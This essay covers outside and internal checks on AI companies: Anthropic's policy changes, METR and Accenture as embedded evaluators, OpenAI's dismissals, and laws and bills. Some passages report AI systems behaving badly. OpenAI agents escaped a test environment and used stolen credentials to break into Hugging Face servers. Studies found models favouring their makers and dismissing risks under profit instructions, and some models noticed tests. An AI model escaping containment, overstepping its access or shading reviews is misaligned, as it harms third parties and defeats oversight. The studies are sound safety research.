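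In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, much like the "b-corp" that Brockman had considered in 2017. It had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But investors' profits no longer have a cap, and at first nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion at the time, so even directors with no personal stake may find it hard to approve a delay that would cost the foundation billions.

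Anthropic announced a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, two months before OpenAI's crisis. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but can choose some of its directors, and under the original plan they would choose a majority within four years. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe. It is a sensible precaution in case the trustees act foolishly, but shareholders could equally use it against trustees who made a wise decision that was expensive for the company.

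The Trust has not had a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced. Its trustees depend on Anthropic for much of their information about the company, and they may enjoy overseeing such an important company. Nothing in the Trust's design prevents Anthropic's staff from threatening to leave if they dislike the trustees' decisions.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind relied on Google's money, so it had little to bargain with. Greater autonomy would have checked Google's power but given more power to DeepMind's founders, who may have sincerely wanted to limit Google's control while also welcoming more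 of their own.

### Promises to stop

People who expect to judge badly under pressure can decide in advance what they will do. Anthropic made such a commitment in 2023 in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise mattered most if stopping became expensive, because the company's leaders would then be most tempted to decide that the danger was small.

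On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- It had found it hard to tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time they finished.
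- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND had described security strong enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

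Some of this was new information, since Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how little governments would do. Anthropic also admitted that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to itself, but wrote that breaking a promise openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later.

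Unclear tests are a poor reason to give Anthropic more discretion. People reason most wishfully when the evidence is ambiguous, which is a reason to let someone else decide whether a model is too dangerous. Anthropic partly agrees, since it wrote that the best long-term solution would probably be for third parties to judge every developer's safety case. To its credit, it also says it applied the stronger safeguards when it was unsure.

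The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it hoped they would follow its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. By Anthropic's own theory of a race to the top, dropping the promise could make it easier for them to weaken their own policies.

Whether a company should bind itself depends on whether an outdated rule or a biased decision would do more harm. Suppose an old rule gives the wrong answer 25% of the time. Leaders who judge the latest evidence fairly are wrong 10% of the time, but leaders who give in to commercial pressure are wrong 40% of the time. The company should then keep the rule if its leaders are more than 50% likely to give in. Because of the bias blind spot, the leaders will probably underestimate that chance. If they put it at 20%, they will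 expect to be wrong only 16% of the time and will drop the rule. The same leaders might think a rival should keep an identical rule.

Anthropic replaced the promise with public goals, which it describes as nonbinding and will grade itself on. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. It also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are taking the same precautions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member contrasting the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek myth, Odysseus knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, so he had his sailors tie him up with a rope that he couldn't undo himself.

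Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On November 30, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei wrote that the company hoped to formalize its voluntary measures over time.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's rivals didn't stop and its own smaller-scale research continued. The forecasters have long warned about rapid AI progress, so they may be inclined to find voluntary measures inadequate, but their estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the delay to have postponed those capabilities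 by a month. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes this particular model safer or persuades other companies that they can wait without losing too much.

The delay is consistent with the February decision, because Anthropic had given up its obligation to pause but could still choose to. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so Anthropic's leaders slowed down when they thought it was right, but the 2023 promise was meant to cover times when they wouldn't want to slow down.

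### Telling the model to refuse

Anthropic has also tried to build a check into Claude. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a document it uses in training to describe how Claude should think and behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. In the past, people seizing power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refused. If AI does their work, this check may disappear unless the AI can also refuse.

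To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. If Claude becomes convinced that helping someone gain enormous power would be for the best, it should take this as a sign that someone has manipulated it or that its reasoning has gone wrong. A founder who concludes that the world will be safest if her own company leads could likewise treat that conclusion as a reason to recheck her reasoning.

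Anthropic writes the constitution for its Claude models and can rewrite it. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something, but it must not resist when Anthropic's official processes decide to correct or retrain it. This rule has a good safety rationale, since a model that resisted correction whenever it disagreed would be dangerous if it was wrong. But the rule also means that leaders who wanted a more obedient model could train one. The constitution covers only general-use Claude models, so specialised models may follow different rules.

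The rule is therefore likely to work better against one employee or executive acting alone than against the company as a whole. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from misusing Claude, though outsiders can't easily judge how strong they are. Its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that companies whose AI can automate research should prevent even their chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff use it. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. That is odd, because a company can restrict its own chief executive whatever its rivals do, even though the controls might slow its research.

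To test the constitution's rule properly, someone at Anthropic would have to ask Claude for help with an illegitimate plan in a situation that Claude believed was real. Even if Claude refused, the refusal would be evidence only about the current version of the model and its constitution.

### Letting staff disagree

Employees are often the first to notice that their company is fooling itself, but they can help only if they can say so. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

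The dispute followed an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

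OpenAI said that an investigation had found the dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule that OpenAI needs in order to protect its models from theft. OpenAI's managers may also have enforced the rule more strictly because the researchers were causing trouble, while sincerely believing that they were only protecting information. An investigator could compare the case with others in which staff shared similar details for a commercial purpose. If OpenAI only warned those employees, its explanation would look much weaker. The researchers have a stake too, because they would prefer to think that they lost their jobs for defending safety rather than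 for carelessness.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Suppose five employees notice the same problem, and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 97%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, this falls to 41%. Managers would then hear fewer complaints, and could easily take that as a sign that the company had become safer.

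## Checks that outsiders place on AI companies

A company can usually undo the checks it places on itself. An outside examiner is harder to overrule, but can also come to depend on the company. Four questions help to show how independent an examiner is:

1. Who chooses the examiner?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the examiner see?
4. Who decides what the public may read?

Letting a company choose its examiner can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five competent examiners would put the risk from a new model at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%, and their average is about right. If the company hires whichever of them gave its last model the lowest risk estimate, it may well get the 4% estimate. If someone else assigned the examiner at random, the estimate would be 10% on average.

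### Auditors who believe their clients

Having a client can also change what an examiner believes. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, asked people to value a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. Everyone read the same information. The auditors gave a public valuation and a private one, and the researchers paid them for the accuracy of the private one.

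Sellers' auditors gave higher valuations than buyers' auditors, in private as well as in public. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore put the private gap at about 30% in an earlier article on this research, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). These auditors seem to have believed their own biased figures, so a rule against lying would not have helped.

The 2002 article also describes a test in which 139 professional auditors judged whether several ambiguous sets of accounts followed the rules. They were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined working for the company itself rather than for a firm doing business with it. They received no fee from this imaginary client and had no history with it. A real client might influence auditors more, because it can end a long and profitable relationship, although auditors also risk lawsuits if they approve a real company's bad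 accounts.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy for inaccurate audit reports in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%.

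The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to penalize.

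Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to do an honest audit, so most of the false reports were probably lies told for money, not motivated reasoning. This matters because a sincerely biased auditor expects to pass a second measurement, so the threat of one deters only auditors who know that the first is wrong. Random assignment and central payment should reduce both lying and bias, because they leave the auditor with no client to please. But the researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

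AI companies would be harder to audit in this way because no instrument measures whether a model is safe, whereas Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and instruments to measure them. Few organisations are qualified to examine frontier models, so few auditors would be available for random assignment. Some parts of an examination can still be repeated. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

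### When having to explain oneself helps

An examiner can also improve a company's own thinking, because its leaders know they will have to explain themselves. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that this effect depends on the audience and the timing. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they decide than what they decide.

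Under other conditions, being held accountable mostly leads people to make better excuses. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, which saves them the effort of working out their own. People who have already committed themselves look for arguments to justify what they did. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, students thought of more objections to their own political opinions if they learned before stating them that they would have to justify them. Students who learned this afterwards became more rigid and defensive.

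Suppose the founder with ten test reports trains the larger model and then has to defend the decision to a regulator. She will probably write an excellent defence. If she had known before opening the reports that an expert would ask how she read each one, she might have noticed that she was checking only the alarming ones for flaws.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

This is a good reason to put examiners inside the company while it is still making its decisions. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei later proposed that the law require such evaluators.

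Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, had begun work. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. This gives the evaluators far better access than they would get from reading a finished report.

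The written terms for publication are also fairly good. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customers' data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms.

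An assessment METR began in August shows how much redactions can matter. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in this assessment that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

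Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is sensible for a company worried about a race, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say which depended on hidden evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing it. They have to trust METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

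METR has contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

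In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR could read but the public could not. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private version's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's sentence was not false, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but someone who wanted the number to sound reassuring would also have chosen the words "not yet".

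### Whether METR and Accenture are independent

Anthropic chose METR, and can presumably end the arrangement, since it entered it voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, answers "No" and gives several reasons:

- METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.
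- METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. These can be worth millions of dollars.
- METR grew out of an organisation funded by what is now Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Some of METR's recent money came through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded.
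- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.

SE Gyges admits being unable to prove that the RAND money was meant for METR. The friendships don't prove that METR is biased, and its criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that it isn't. The friendships are still a reason for caution, because an examiner who likes the people being examined may give them the benefit of the doubt without noticing. Auditors of public companies have to avoid many such ties, even if they feel sure they could be fair.

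METR's need for access to Anthropic is probably more of a problem than the free tokens. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive without gifts from Anthropic. But it can't examine a company that refuses it access. It also works with several of Anthropic's competitors, which can see how it treats the companies that grant it access. In October 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving agents and found new weaknesses.

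Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic will pay it directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other customer. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Accenture is large enough to do without any single contract, but that may not prevent bias, since the professional auditors who only imagined a client were also free to disappoint it.

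Anthropic acknowledged the problem, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The experiments on disclosure suggest that admitting a conflict doesn't remove it. The AI companies could copy the most promising part of the Gujarat experiment without waiting for a law, by setting up a pooled fund and having someone else assign the evaluators.

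### What happened to embedded bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors are more independent than embedded evaluators currently are. The government chooses them, and a bank can't dismiss them. Banks pay for some of this supervision through fees, but they can't withhold those fees after a bad report.

Even with these protections, bank examiners have sometimes grown too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to bankers and a culture that discouraged them from speaking up. One person told his team of seeing banks begin to capture their examiners within three weeks.

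Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. As Bernstein reported for ProPublica in *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), she concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months but denied that her findings were the reason. The courts threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman.

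These are the worst cases, and broader studies are more encouraging. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans but didn't grow more slowly. The choice of examiner also matters. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did.

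Two teams of evaluators who answer to different organisations could take turns assessing an AI company. A persistent gap between their findings would show that at least one team was biased, even if nobody knew in advance which. Rotating individual evaluators would also help, though each newcomer would need time to understand the company.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the largest frontier developers assess their own models without an outside examiner. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law mainly makes it illegal for a company to say one thing in its framework and do another, which deters lying more than self-deception.

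SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, so they can take unwelcome evidence to someone with no stake in ignoring it. If employees who assess or manage serious risks have reasonable grounds to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, their company may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

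The protection covers only reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It doesn't cover reports to independent evaluators such as METR, although one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. An engineer outside the safety teams may also have weaker protection, even if she is the first to notice that something is wrong.

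The federal government examines some models before their release. According to ABC News, companies voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a little-known agency created under President Biden. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. This arrangement limits companies' influence over who the examiners are and who pays them, since the examiners work for the public.

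The AI testing framework does poorly on publication. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Thirty days before a release is also late. By then the company has trained the model, probably used it internally, and promised it to customers, so its leaders are likely to be defending a decision they have already made.

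The framework may not be entirely voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they didn't return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Because nobody has published the rules, companies can't easily prepare for this check, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

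### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could have good information about a model but no fixed standard to judge it against, and wishful thinking does the most harm in ambiguous cases. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. The company would have to convince the government that the model is safe, whereas today only its own leaders have to be convinced. But approval at release, like the 30-day window, does little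 about risks that arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the banking model. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could lead to limits on how fast models' abilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability gives leaders a financial reason to look for bad news, since they would pay for more of the harm caused by missing it. It can't do this for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if AI progress has doubled in speed.

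Regulators also have to act on good information. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues reported a second experiment in Gujarat, in which many more inspections of industrial plants did little to reduce average pollution. The regulator punished the extreme polluters, and it was already finding most of them. Similarly, an AI regulator with excellent evaluators would make little difference if it never blocked a model.

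### Governments have a stake too

Governments also want the power that AI confers, including better weapons, faster economic growth and an advantage over their rivals. Officials gain influence if companies need their permission. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, President Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. A government examiner may therefore play down a danger for the same reasons as a company, or exaggerate one to punish a company that the president dislikes. Moving the decision from an executive to an official might not make it less biased.

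Outside checks can work even if every examiner has a stake in the outcome, as long as those stakes differ from the company's and from one another's. A federal official, a state attorney general, a court and a nonprofit are unlikely to want the same answer every time. People can also vote a government out and challenge its decisions in court, but most people affected by an AI company have no such power over its leaders.

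This reply fails when the government and the companies have the same stakes. If both want American firms to stay ahead of China, neither has much reason to ask whether that goal justifies the speed of development. The reply also fails if the government works in secret, since voters and courts can't correct a decision they never hear about. Government access therefore makes the fourth question more important, because officials who have full access but can't publish anything can't check the government's own wishful thinking.

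### Whether an AI system could be the neutral reviewer

An AI reviewer owns no shares in the company and has no friends there, and it could read all the documents, which would be too many for six people. Two papers from September 2026 suggest that it may still favour one side.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models are less critical of the companies that made them. They chose 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Their 25 kinds of prompt included asking whether the article was correct and how it reflected on the chief executive. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

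Some scandals are worse than others, and some AI models are gentler about every company, so a simple average would mislead. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for both. For example, it estimates how much more favourable xAI's models were about xAI than expected, given how they treated other companies and how other models treated xAI. A partiality of 1 would mean that a model was as favourable as possible about its maker and as unfavourable as possible about every other company, and 0 would mean no favouritism.

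| Company | Estimated partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects are small. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is about 0.14. No user could detect a tilt like OpenAI's in a single conversation, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of conversations.

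The study doesn't establish the cause. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, deliberately or by accident, for instance by training them on text written by its own enthusiastic staff. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop such a tendency independently of its developers' intentions. At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Two Claude models wrote in at least 23 answers that they might be in a test.

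So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, studied how a commercial goal affects an AI reviewer. Eight models from eight companies played an assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read a document with an ambiguous warning, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, and a reassuring comment from an internal expert. In some trials, the instructions also told the model that its main objective was to maximise the company's profitability. They warned it against both raising false alarms and missing real risks. So ran 3,600 trials, some with a reworded profit instruction.

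The profit instruction made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4%. They also rated the same problems as less severe. In their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of cases, but the share of cases in which they used financial arguments to dismiss it rose from 24% to 36%.

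So calls this motivated reasoning and cites Kunda. The behavior closely resembles motivated reasoning in people, but nobody knows whether a model has wishes or believes itself objective, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A simpler explanation is that the models followed their instructions. In reply, So points out that an equally forceful instruction to put safety first had almost no effect, which is odd if the models were merely following instructions. The dispute hardly matters to a board, because either way about 14 fewer of every 100 ambiguous warnings would reach it, and it wouldn't know which ones were missing.

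OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to dismiss a risk, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba barely changed. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell to about 3 points when it reasoned for longer. All eight models were well behind the best of late 2026, and all of them raised the alarm when the danger was obvious. But in a further experiment on four of the models, even a mild instruction to use "sound business judgment" had nearly as large an effect as one to maximise profit.

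Anyone using an AI reviewer should therefore ask a version of the four questions about it, especially who chooses the model and who writes its instructions. METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's product may have helped assess Anthropic. Analysing data is very different from discussing a scandal, and nothing suggests that this skewed METR's findings. Still, METR could repeat the most important analyses with another company's model.

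In Finke and Casper's study, the AI judges that scored the answers showed no favouritism towards their own makers' models, probably because the researchers hadn't told them which model had written each answer. An evaluator could easily apply the same safeguard by removing company names from safety reports before an AI reviewer reads them. The evaluator could also mix in reports with known faults to see how many the reviewer catches.
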